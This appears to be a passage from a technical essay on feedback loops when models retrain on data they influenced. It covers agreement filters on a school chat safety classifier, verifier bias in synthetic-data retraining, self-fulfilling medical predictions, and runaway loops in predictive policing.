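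Finding a stable model can also be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once *εβ*/*γ* rises even slightly above 1, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with many possible moves, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. This holds even when the loss is squared error and the data shift linearly with the model. In the worst case, the number of retraining steps grows exponentially, however the operator chooses the models.

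Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by using many models instead of one. The operator keeps every version that a suitable learning method produces and picks one at random for each prediction. Averaged over the data that this mixture produces, no fixed model would do noticeably better than the mixture. The result needs no assumption about how people react to predictions, so it covers cutoffs and sudden jumps. In the example where ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1, a learner's predictions approach the optimum, ½, if it trains on all past data instead of only the latest round.

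Their other paper reduces the number of models an operator must deploy to find such a mixture. They note that a platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs roughly *d* log(1/*δ*) releases, where *d* is the number of parameters and *δ* is the permitted error. This is a large improvement for a small model but offers little for a classifier with millions of parameters. The proofs also assume convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

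### Why an agreement filter makes every model stable

All these results concern how well a model fits the data it receives. An admission check that compares reports with the model's own predictions changes which data the model receives. In the strictest case, the consequence has a short proof.

Let *h*_θ(*x*) be the label that model *θ* gives to message *x*. Users submit pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the label they think is right, and the filter keeps a pair only if *y* = *h*_θ(*x*). The loss is 1 for a classification error and 0 for a correct classification. The model's label matches the user's on every pair the filter keeps, so its average loss on those pairs is 0, the lowest possible. The current model is therefore a best fit to the filtered data, which makes it a stable point.

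The proof doesn't depend on the truth, the share of honest users or the quality of the model. A filter that labels every message harmless is stable under this rule, and so is one that labels every message a threat. The performative risk on the kept data is also 0 for every model, so every model is optimal as well as stable. An operator who measured accuracy on accepted reports would get 100% every term, because the errors would show up only in the reports that the check had thrown away.

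If users report only mistakes, a strict filter discards all their feedback. The proof matters more when users also confirm decisions or label messages without seeing the model's answer, because the filter can then keep plenty of data and the operator may believe the model is learning from it.

The current model is not always the only best fit, however. If the filter drops every report about gaming banter, the accepted reports contain no banter, and a model that labelled it harmless would fit them just as well. The result of retraining then depends on the rest of the training set. Suppose the school's first filter was the best fit to its original training data, which contained many real threats with the words "you're dead". When the school retrains on those data together with the accepted reports, the first filter still has the lowest possible loss on the original data and makes no errors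 on the accepted reports, so no other model has a lower total loss. New data from another source could make a better model fit best, but the accepted reports alone cannot.

Classifiers also usually train on log loss rather than directly on the number of errors. Log loss is −ln *p* when the model gives the reported label a probability of *p*. If a user agrees with a label that the model gave 70%, the loss on that report is 0.36, and raising the model's confidence to 95% would reduce it to 0.05. Retraining on agreeing reports therefore tends to raise the model's confidence in decisions it has already made, even if no labels change. If a school later relaxed the rule so that the check dropped only reports that contradicted scores above 90%, more of its old errors might by then be above that threshold.

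The convergence theorem doesn't apply to a filter like this. It guarantees a single stable point, but here every model is stable, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. When the loss counts classification errors, it fails the theorem's condition on the loss because it is flat between jumps and has no curvature to steer retraining towards a single model.

Changing the loss doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model gives each phrase a numerical rating *θ*, users report ratings *z*, and the loss is ½(*z* − *θ*)², so that *β* = *γ* = 1. If the filter keeps only reports equal to *θ*, moving the model by one unit moves the kept data by one unit, so the sensitivity *ε* is exactly 1. The theorem requires it to be less than 1. Two filters that start with different ratings stay the same distance apart after every round. Farina and Perdomo proved that a stable model can be found efficiently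 even at this boundary, but finding one here is trivial and worthless because every rating is stable.

A filter with a cutoff can also make the data change abruptly after a small change in the model. The school's check drops reports that contradict a score above 90%. Suppose forty similar gaming messages all score 90.1%, so the check drops every report about them. If a small change to the model lowers those scores to 89.9%, the check accepts all of those reports. The change in the model can be arbitrarily small while the change in the data stays the same size, so no finite *ε* describes it. Such jumps matter less when scores are spread out, because a small change then moves only a few messages across the cutoff. But the messages in a blind spot are alike and tend to get similar scores, so they are likely to cross together.

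Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures allows for jumps, but it guarantees only that the operator couldn't have done better on the data that came in. Under a strict agreement filter, the original model already meets that standard.

### How far a report may differ from the model

Most real checks allow some disagreement, and how much they allow can decide whether an error lasts for two rounds or forever. Suppose the school's filter also rates how hurtful a phrase is, from 0 (harmless) to 5. The true rating of the room 12 joke is 3, but the filter starts at 0. Pupils who know what the phrase means submit ratings spread evenly from 2 to 4. After each round, the filter adopts the average of the accepted reports, or keeps its old rating if the check accepted none.

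If the check accepts only reports within 1 of the current rating of 0, it rejects every truthful report, because they are all above 1. The rating then stays at 0 however many pupils write in. If the check accepts reports within 2.5, it accepts the truthful reports between 2 and 2.5, and the rating moves to their average, 2.25. In the next round it accepts reports up to 4.75, which includes all of them, and the rating moves to 3.

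The outcome changes abruptly at a tolerance of 2, the distance between the starting rating and the nearest truthful report. The filter reaches 3 in two rounds if the tolerance is greater than this, and never moves if it is smaller. The table also shows two cases with other starting points.

| Accepts reports within | Starting rating | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
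|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.65 | 2.925 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With a tolerance of 1.2 and a starting rating of 1, the check at first accepts only a few of the lowest reports. Each new rating brings slightly higher reports within the tolerance, and the correction takes four rounds. An operator who looked after the first round would see that the check had rejected 90% of the truthful reports, even though the correction had begun.

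The last row shows that accepting reports isn't enough to correct a wrong rating. A filter that rates the joke at 2.6 and accepts reports within 0.5 of that rating accepts those from 2.1 to 3.1, which is half of all the reports. Their average is 2.6, so the rating never changes. The check keeps only reports in a band centred on the filter's current rating, so they seem to confirm it. This depends on the reports being evenly spread. If more of them clustered around 3, the accepted band would contain more reports above 2.6 than below it, and the rating would slowly rise.

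So retraining can correct an error only if the reports that pass the check differ, on average, from the model's current predictions. Collecting more reports doesn't help if the check removes all the ones that would change that average.

A wider tolerance also has drawbacks. Suppose equal numbers of trolls and honest pupils now report on the joke, and every troll rates it 0. If a filter starts at the correct rating of 3 and accepts reports within 1 of its current rating, it rejects all the trolls' reports and keeps all the honest ones. Its rating stays at 3, while an unfiltered average would fall to 1.5. But if the same filter starts at 0, it accepts only the trolls' reports. Widening the tolerance to 2.5 lets in some honest reports, and the rating climbs over several rounds, but it only approaches 1.5 because by then the filter accepts every report. No single tolerance is best for both starting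 points, and the operator often doesn't know which starting point applies.

### Self-fulfilling predictions and self-confirming data

In the bank example, the prediction changes what happens to the borrower, whereas in the school's case, blocking the gamer's message doesn't change what it means. Both cases can leave records that support a wrong model, but they need different remedies.

A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring about the outcome it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton named the idea in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. His best-known example is a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because they did. The rumour was false when it began, but anyone who looks only at the result will think it was right.

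Medical models can do this without losing accuracy. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model used to guide treatment can harm a group of patients and still distinguish well between those who will do badly and those who will do well. Suppose a hospital treats two equally large groups of patients, and 30% of group A and 60% of group B survive for two years. A model predicts these rates correctly. Doctors decide that the treatment is too demanding for group A, given its poor prospects, and stop giving it to them. Group A's survival rate then falls to 10%.

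One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example it rises from 0.65 to 0.77 because doctors who followed the model let more of group A die.

The hospital could notice that something had changed, since the model predicted 30% survival for group A and only 10% survived. But if it responds by retraining, the new model predicts 10%, doctors continue to withhold treatment, and 10% survive. The new model is stable and its predictions match the outcomes, so the hospital no longer sees a mismatch that could alert it to the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that a model whose predicted rates match the actual ones both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions, because deploying it changed nothing. A hospital that hopes a model will improve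 care should therefore expect the model's predictions to diverge from the outcomes, and should find out why before retraining.

Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Staff arrange extra care for those patients, fewer of them return, and the model appears to have been wrong about the ones whom the care kept out of hospital.

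Self-confirming data are records that agree with a prediction because the prediction determined what was recorded, without affecting the outcome. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed a related idea for games in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In such an equilibrium, each player's beliefs match everything the player sees but may be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. For example, a shopkeeper might refuse credit to all customers from one street because he believes they never pay their debts. Refusing them credit does not make them less honest, but he never finds out whether they would have paid, so nothing in the shop's accounts contradicts his belief.

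Fybish and Susnjak similarly distinguish between kinds of feedback loop. In an outcome feedback loop, a decision changes the result that the model later learns from, as when a high interest rate causes a borrower to default. In a model feedback loop, earlier decisions select the training data, as when a bank has repayment records only for the loans it approved. Police records can be selective in the same way if officers mostly record crime in the places they patrol because of a forecast.

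*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a hospital that uses a machine to supply oxygen to the blood of patients with failing lungs, but only if a model gives them at least a 10% chance of survival. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant might fall below that cutoff. Their survival could then get worse because they no longer receive the treatment, which would make the model's prediction self-fulfilling. Meanwhile, the machines may improve until many of these patients would benefit, but the hospital would have no records of such patients on the machine to learn this from.

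A prediction may prevent learning even when it is correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) separates transformative prophecies, which change the outcome, from operative ones, which only change how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. The prediction did not harm that patient, but the record looks the same as that of a patient treatment would have saved. Doctors who rely on such records can't tell how often they were wrong. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. This leaves less data to learn from, and there may be few such patients if doctors usually follow the model.

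A safety classifier usually faces self-confirming data. Whether "you're dead tonight" was a threat depends on what the gamer meant and how his friend would have understood it, and blocking the message didn't make it a threat. The error persists because the check discards his report. The school's records then contain a message labelled as a threat and no accepted objection to that label. Someone auditing those records without rereading the message would conclude that the filter was right.

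A filter can, however, sometimes change the messages it receives. A pupil whose harmless messages keep getting blocked may become angry enough to write a real threat. Users may also change their wording to get past a filter, which makes its old predictions less accurate. A filter can also drive away the people it misjudges. Suppose that out of 100 messages containing "you're dead", five are threats and 95 are gaming banter. If most of the gamers tire of being blocked and switch apps, so that only five of the banter messages remain, the share of threats rises from 5% to 50%. The filter would seem far more precise, although it hadn't learned anything and no message had changed its meaning. This effect is partly performative, because the filter changed who used the chat, but the remaining gamers would still be right to object to having their banter blocked.

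The distinction determines what evidence exists. When a hospital withholds treatment from everyone in a group, nobody knows which of them would have lived, and the hospital can find out only by treating some similar patients. A wrongly blocked message is easier to investigate because the message still exists, the sender knows what it meant, and his rejected report may still be on file. The school could correct the error by having someone read that report without first using the filter to check whether it was plausible.

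## Retraining on data that a verifier has passed

Someone who reads the gamer's report without consulting the filter is acting as a verifier, a person or model that accepts or rejects data before an operator trains on them. When a classifier checks its own feedback, every model is a stable point of retraining. An outside verifier prevents this because its verdicts don't depend on the current model's predictions, but the classifier can then learn the verifier's mistakes instead.

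Most research on verifiers concerns synthetic data (training examples generated by a model), and checking such data usually helps. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on another model's unchecked answers did worse than the model that wrote them, even though it had 50 times as many training examples (10 million). Checking the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The gain can also be small. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares AI agents trained on all of a teacher model's recorded runs with agents trained only on the runs that passed a verifier. On the harder set of tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 55.4 with half the data, and on the other set it rose only from 56.0 to 56.4. Each score has a reported uncertainty of two to three points.

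### How the verifier's beliefs take over

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when the verifier is wrong and the process repeats. Their model predicts a number *y* from a list of features *x*, using weights *θ*. The true weights are *θ*\*, and the verifier's best guess at them is *θ*_c. In each round the model generates new examples, the verifier answers yes or no to each one, and the model retrains on those that passed. The verifier accepts an example if

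|*y* − *x*ᵀ*θ*_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *σ*_c.

The left side is the gap between the example and the verifier's own prediction. On the right, *r* is the verifier's limit on how far the true weights could be from its best guess, and *σ*_c allows for ordinary noise. A smaller *r* makes the verifier stricter. Yi and colleagues call the distance between *θ*_c and *θ*\* the verifier's bias, and assume it is at most *r*.

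Their simplest version has a single number to estimate, which could be how hurtful the room 12 joke is. Suppose 100 honest pupils rate it. Their ratings form a bell curve around the true value of 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter adopts their average. The filter then generates ratings of its own in a bell curve around that average, a verifier keeps those between two limits, and the filter adopts the average of what is left. After one round, its expected squared error is approximately

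*m*₂/*n*₁ + *m*₁² + (*m*₂² + *m*₁*m*₃)/*n*₀,

compared with 1/*n*₀ before. Here *n*₀ is the number of real ratings and *n*₁ the number of generated ratings that passed. The other three terms describe what the verifier's limits would do to a bell curve centred on the truth: *m*₁ is how far they shift its average, *m*₂ is the share of its variance that they leave, and *m*₃ measures how lopsided they make it.

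The formula shows that using a verifier lowers variance but can add bias. A verifier that accepts ratings from 1.5 to 4.5 is centred on the truth, so *m*₁ and *m*₃ are 0. With plenty of generated ratings, it reduces the expected squared error from 0.010 to about 0.003. A verifier that accepts ratings from 1 to 4 is centred on 2.5 and raises the error to about 0.056. Nearly all of that error comes from *m*₁², which more real ratings would not remove.

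Over many rounds, the bias wins. Yi and colleagues proved that, for some number *ρ* below 1,

E‖*θ*ₖ − *θ*_c‖² ≤ *ρ*²ᵏ E‖*θ*₀ − *θ*_c‖² + noise,

where *θ*ₖ is the model after *k* rounds. The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The starting model's influence shrinks by a constant factor each round, and the true weights *θ*\* don't appear in the bound at all. The model ends at the verifier's best guess, which is the only stable point.

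The table tracks the joke's rating under two verifiers, both centred on 2.5, assuming the filter generates enough ratings that chance has no effect.

| Verifier accepts | Starting rating | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 2.50 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 2.77 | 2.65 | 2.58 | 2.50 |
| 1.75 to 3.25 | 0 | 2.13 | 2.44 | 2.49 | 2.50 |
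| 1.75 to 3.25 | 3 | 2.59 | 2.51 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Ratings above 2.5 fall because the upper limit cuts off more of the generated ratings than the lower limit does, and ratings below 2.5 rise for the opposite reason. The stricter verifier only moves the filter to 2.5 sooner. This shift greatly improves a filter that began with a blind spot at 0 but worsens one that was already right, so an operator who tested the verifier only on bad filters would overestimate how well it works.

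Yi and colleagues also show that if the verifier rejects ratings that are too high but none that are too low, each round removes the highest ratings and the estimate falls indefinitely. Something similar could happen to a safety classifier that labels its own training messages if reviewers look only for threats it has wrongly marked harmless. Each round would remove only those errors, and the classifier could become steadily stricter.

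### Three experiments

Yi and colleagues first simulated the regression with a biased verifier for 60 rounds, increasing the sample from 100 to 5,500. The model converged to the verifier's guess instead of the truth, and it converged faster when *r* was smaller. With an unbiased verifier, retraining on filtered data worked better throughout than retraining on unfiltered data. These results confirm the mathematics, but the simulation makes the same assumptions as the theory.

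The second experiment used an image generator trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. The verifier was a separate model trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, it kept for retraining the 10% of generated images of each digit that it scored as most realistic. Yi and colleagues measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. After 40 rounds, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, image quality collapsed. The best verifier had itself been trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. Yi and colleagues think even the best verifier rejected too many of the digit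 styles that are hard to draw.

In the third test, a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, wrote news summaries and was retrained each round on the 12.5% that the verifier scored highest. The summaries improved for several rounds and then levelled off, whereas unfiltered retraining brought no clear gain over 15 rounds. This supports the claim that filtering helps. But the verifier scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary, which served as the correct answer, so the test can't show a language model converging to a verifier's errors.

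### When users supply the data

In these experiments the model generates the data, so each round's bias feeds into the next. Pupils' reports don't come from the filter, so the verifier's bias still does harm but doesn't compound. If honest pupils send in fresh ratings every term, still centred on 3, a verifier that accepts 1 to 4 passes ratings that average 2.77, regardless of the filter's current output. The filter moves to 2.77 in the first round and stays there.

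Strictness matters more with user reports than in Yi and colleagues' theorem. The verifier that accepts only 1.75 to 3.25 would hold the filter at 2.59 permanently, further from the truth than the lenient verifier would. If the truth lay well outside the verifier's limits, which the theorem rules out, hardly any honest report would pass. The verifier would then cause the lock-in, so replacing the classifier wouldn't end it.

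Reports also supply labels that a model would rarely produce. Yi and colleagues' proof keeps the number of accepted examples equal in every direction in which the features vary, which is roughly like guaranteeing every topic its share. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, drop that guarantee but give the verifier perfect knowledge of the truth. When the model's answers vary little compared with its errors, the verifier passes mostly cases that the model already gets right. A filter that nearly always labels gaming banter as a threat would generate hardly any correctly labelled banter, so even a perfect verifier would leave banter almost absent from the training set, a gap that the gamer's report could fill.

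Sheen and Zhou also found that a stricter check can increase error when training updates only some of a model's weights, partly because fewer examples pass. When training updates all the weights and the check's tolerance is small compared with the variation in the model's answers, the starting error shrinks by a constant factor each round. That agrees with Yi and colleagues' result for an unbiased verifier.

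Some systems, such as Sangfor's, mix real and generated examples. If the automatic steps that screen the generated examples are biased, that bias could carry over into the guardrail even if the team had judged every real example correctly.

An outside verifier doesn't have to be the best available. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models on medical, legal and financial questions, with another model judging the answers. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive judge, scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge tested. With a much weaker judge, LFM2 24B, the smallest model ended up worse than before training.

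Qwen3 8B also ended below its untrained score when it judged its own training. Yet on the hard medical questions, it agreed with the reference judges about as well as Gemma 4 26B (F1 of about 0.76 for both). Plesner and colleagues did not run controlled repeats or identify the cause, and their reference judges are models too. Still, the comparison suggests that an operator should consider where a judge's errors come from as well as how many it makes.

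### When a model's decisions return as labels

A school might treat every blocked message that nobody complains about as a confirmed threat. No verifier checks these labels, and the next filter learns from them as if people had supplied them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies how far a bias can grow this way.

They imagine a set of photos of female health workers in which two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always picks the likelier label calls them all nurses, and if its labels join the training data, the share of nurses in that data rises. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses gets more individual photos wrong but keeps the overall share the same. A safety filter with a threshold behaves like the first classifier, since it gives the same label to all messages that it can't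 tell apart.

In their theory, people label *m* new examples each round and the current model labels *k*. If training adds at most *δ* to whatever bias the data already have, the model's bias never exceeds

*δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

When the data have a bias of *b*, the model's bias is at most *b* + *δ*, and its labels make up a share *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the new data. The new data are therefore no more biased than the old once *b* reaches *δk*/*m*. Adding *δ* to that gives the formula for the limit on the model's bias. If the model supplies half the new labels, the limit is 2*δ*. At 80%, it is 5*δ*, and with no human labels there is no limit.

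Taori and Hashimoto tested this on two image tasks. In the first, half the pictures showed dogs, and the model began with little bias. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Overall accuracy still improved in both cases because the training set kept growing.

The second task used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model predicted "female" for 90% of them, so *δ* was about 20 points and the formula's upper limit for the share was 100%. After 16 rounds, the share predicted female was 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied half. Human labels didn't prevent the increase even when they made up half the total, because the training method itself exaggerated the imbalance.

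The human labels in this theory are a fair sample of all cases, but user reports are not, and an agreement filter makes them even less representative. If the school accepts only reports that match its filter, they add to *k* rather than *m*, even though people wrote them.

### Judges who have seen the prediction

Human judges who follow a model's predictions can also pass its errors back to it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, in which roughly 10% of patients died. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the clinician believed it, the simulation recorded a death, assuming the patient would have received only palliative care. The model then retrained on those records.

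When clinicians always believed the model, false alarms kept rising from an initial 20% of survivors. In one test, the model's ability to rank patients by risk barely changed during this rise, so the usual measure of accuracy didn't reveal the problem. A model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated outperformed one updated every year, although yearly updates were better when predictions didn't affect the records. The damage grew more slowly when clinicians followed the model only some of the time.

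In a second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues tried to find the corrupted labels afterwards. On a credit dataset, none of the three detection methods they compared did better than chance. Keeping the original training data helped, because those labels were made before the model could influence them.

They also compared two ways of halving the errors that got into the records. Correcting a random half of the model's false alarms preserved its accuracy better than raising the threshold until it made half as many. Raising the threshold removes only the errors closest to it, whereas random correction also removes some that the model makes with high confidence. The school's check has the same weakness as the higher threshold because it accepts only reports about borderline messages.

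These simulations are deliberately severe, and newer evidence from a working hospital shows a milder effect. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration among patients at a Toronto hospital since 2020, and used the findings to simulate retraining. Each retraining lowered the ranking measure by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated.

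The CHARTwatch labels are wrong in the opposite direction, because successful treatment makes a correct alert look false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* warns that a hospital could misread the resulting fall in measured accuracy and update or abandon a model that works. The number of hospitals that already face the retraining problem is also unclear, since the systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found signs that many models in use have no plan for updates.

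When the true outcome can't be recovered later, Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions both before and just after they see the prediction. They would do this for a random sample of patients to limit the disruption. The difference shows how much the prediction influences the clinicians. The school could do the same with little effort. A teacher who reads "you're dead tonight, bring your whole squad" next to a 95% threat score may judge it differently from one who reads the message before seeing the score.

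## Runaway loops in predictive policing

A prediction can influence how a person judges a case, and it can also affect whether anyone looks at the case. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely, police patrol those areas, and the crimes they record feed into the next forecast. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of this loop in unusual detail, and much of it applies to moderators who review only what a classifier flags.

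### Drug arrests in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compares two maps of drug crime in Oakland, California. The first shows the police department's drug arrests in 2010. The second shows an estimate of how many drug users lived in each square of a grid, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents are largely non-white and on low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

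They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its area for a while. Squares with the highest predictions get extra patrols the next day. The algorithm used no data on race, but it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the estimates showed roughly equal drug use. It had reproduced the pattern in the arrests without any feedback.

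To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police find more crime where they spend more time. Whenever the algorithm sent a patrol to a square, they increased the crimes observed there by 20% and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. Compared with a run on the original data, the predicted rate in targeted squares then rose increasingly above the rate elsewhere.

The 20% was an assumption, and people don't always buy or use drugs where they live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's reply to critics, argues that the loop doesn't depend on an accurate map of drug use, because even representative records would become unrepresentative once the algorithm began directing patrols. Earthquake forecasting avoids this problem because "you have seismographs everywhere", a phrase quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), so a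 forecast doesn't affect which earthquakes are recorded.

### An urn for two neighbourhoods

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop simply enough to allow proofs. In the model, a precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one red ball for every recorded crime in A and one black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to A if it was red or B if it was black. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn; otherwise the urn stays the same.

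The share of red balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer goes to A tomorrow. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be in proportion to crime, so an area with 40% of the crime should get 40% of the patrols.

Suppose first that a visit to either area has the same chance of finding a crime. Patrols should then be split evenly, but nothing in the urn pulls the share of red balls toward 50%. If 60% of the balls are red, about 60% of patrols go to A, and about 60% of new balls are red. The share varies by chance early on, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, so it settles near whatever value it has reached.

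The final share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has the starting numbers of red and black balls as its two parameters. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black, the share of red will end between about 59% and 65% in 95 runs out of 100, even though the areas have identical crime rates. More starting data make the final share less random, but they also preserve any imbalance in the original records. Every split is a stable point, as every model was under a strict agreement filter.

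Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If *x* is the share of red balls, the next ball to go in is red with probability

0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)).

From an even start, 47.6% of new balls are red, which is exactly A's true share of the crime. But once the urn's share of red has fallen to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red, because B now gets more patrols as well as having slightly more crime. The share of red is always lower among new balls than in the urn, so the urn's share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues proved that it tends to zero with probability 1, so a difference of one percentage point in crime eventually puts practically every patrol in B.

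However, A's share can take a very long time to reach its limit. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), a mathematical study of urns of this kind, gives a formula for the typical path. At rates of 10% and 11%, the number of records has to grow about 72-fold before A's share falls from 50% to 40%, and about 17-billion-fold before it reaches 10%. A precinct that started with 1,000 records would need some 670,000 patrols for the first step. At rates of 10% and 20%, the number of records has to grow only 1.9-fold and 45-fold for the same two steps. Discarding old records also speeds up the drift, since new ones then count for more, and PredPol trains on a limited window. So the theorem is a poor guide to what happens when two areas have similar rates, and a better one when their rates differ a lot.

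Area A also keeps producing records forever in this model, though their share of the total shrinks toward zero. The records continue because the officer chooses between areas by a weighted coin toss. If the officer always went to the area with more records, a precinct that began with 609 records in one area and 379 in the other would never patrol the second area again, whatever its crime rate.

### What residents' reports change

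Police also learn about crimes when residents call them, and in the model residents call at the same rate wherever the officer is. Suppose that reports come in from A and B at rates of 10% and 11%, matching the true rates, and that discoveries and reports each have a weight of one half. On an average day the urn then gains 0.05*x* + 0.05 red balls and 0.055(1 − *x*) + 0.055 black ones. The share stops moving when the new balls are exactly as red as the urn:

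*x* = (0.05 + 0.05*x*) / (0.16 − 0.005*x*).

This simplifies to *x*² − 22*x* + 10 = 0, whose relevant solution is 11 − √111, or about 0.464. Area A ends with 46.4% of the patrols, slightly less than its true 47.6% share of the crime. It would have ended with none without the reports.

In Ensign and colleagues' general version, *d* is the rate of discovery in an area, *r* the rate of reports, and *w*_d and *w*_r are the weights of the two sources. The long-run share solves

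Δ*x*² − (Δ + *R*)*x* + *w*_r *r*_A = 0,

where Δ = *w*_d(*d*_B − *d*_A) and *R* = *w*_r(*r*_A + *r*_B). The table shows A's long-run share of patrols for several weights, still assuming that discoveries and reports both match the true crime rates.

| Weight on residents' reports | Rates of 10% and 11% | Rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
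| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 100% (the true share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Giving reports any weight prevents total lock-in, because reports from A keep arriving however rarely the officer goes there. The remaining bias depends heavily on that weight and on the difference in crime rates between the areas. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a problem for predictive policing in general, because forecasts are useful only where crime rates differ, and that difference drives the feedback.

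"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tested the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The area with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 balls, the second-highest area with 379, and a randomly chosen area with 7. Estimated drug use gave the three areas 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. If patrols were proportional to these rates, the top area would get 56.7% of them when paired with the second-highest area and 61.0% when paired with the random area. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. When only incidents discovered by patrols added balls, both pairings converged over 1,000 simulated days on sending every patrol to the top area.

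When discoveries and reports were weighted equally, the simulations settled much closer to the true values but still missed them. The quadratic puts the busiest area at about 59.9% against the runner-up and 65.9% against the random area, which is three to five percentage points too high.

### Discounting what the system went looking for

Ensign and colleagues filter the forecasting model's input and leave the model unchanged. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball from the urn, and a new ball is added for that crime only if the second ball is a different colour from the first. If *x* is the share of red balls and *λ*_A and *λ*_B are the crime rates in A and B, the daily chance of adding a red ball becomes *x* × *λ*_A × (1 − *x*), and that of adding a black ball becomes (1 − *x*) × *λ*_B × *x*. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so red and black balls are added in the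 ratio of the true crime rates, however uneven the patrols are.

If the officer makes 900 patrols in A and 100 in B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime, the officer will find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. A model trained on all of these records would conclude that A has nine times as much crime as B. The filter drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves about nine from each.

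Weighting the records has the same effect as dropping some of them, but keeps all the data. Each record counts in inverse proportion to the chance that the system sent an officer to its area, so the 90 crimes in A count as 90/0.9 = 100 and the 10 in B as 10/0.1 = 100. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952 for samples in which some people were more likely to be picked than others. Only crimes that officers discover need this correction, because residents' calls don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues therefore exempt those calls from the filter and adjust their weight separately.

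An admission check that favours agreement with the model does the opposite. Suppose the police distrusted surprising discoveries and kept each record with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols. They would keep 90% of the 90 records from A and 10% of the 10 from B.

| Rule for discoveries | Kept from A | Kept from B | A's share of kept records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 90 | 10 | 90% |
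| Discount expected discoveries | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Discount surprising discoveries | 81 | 1 | 98.8% |

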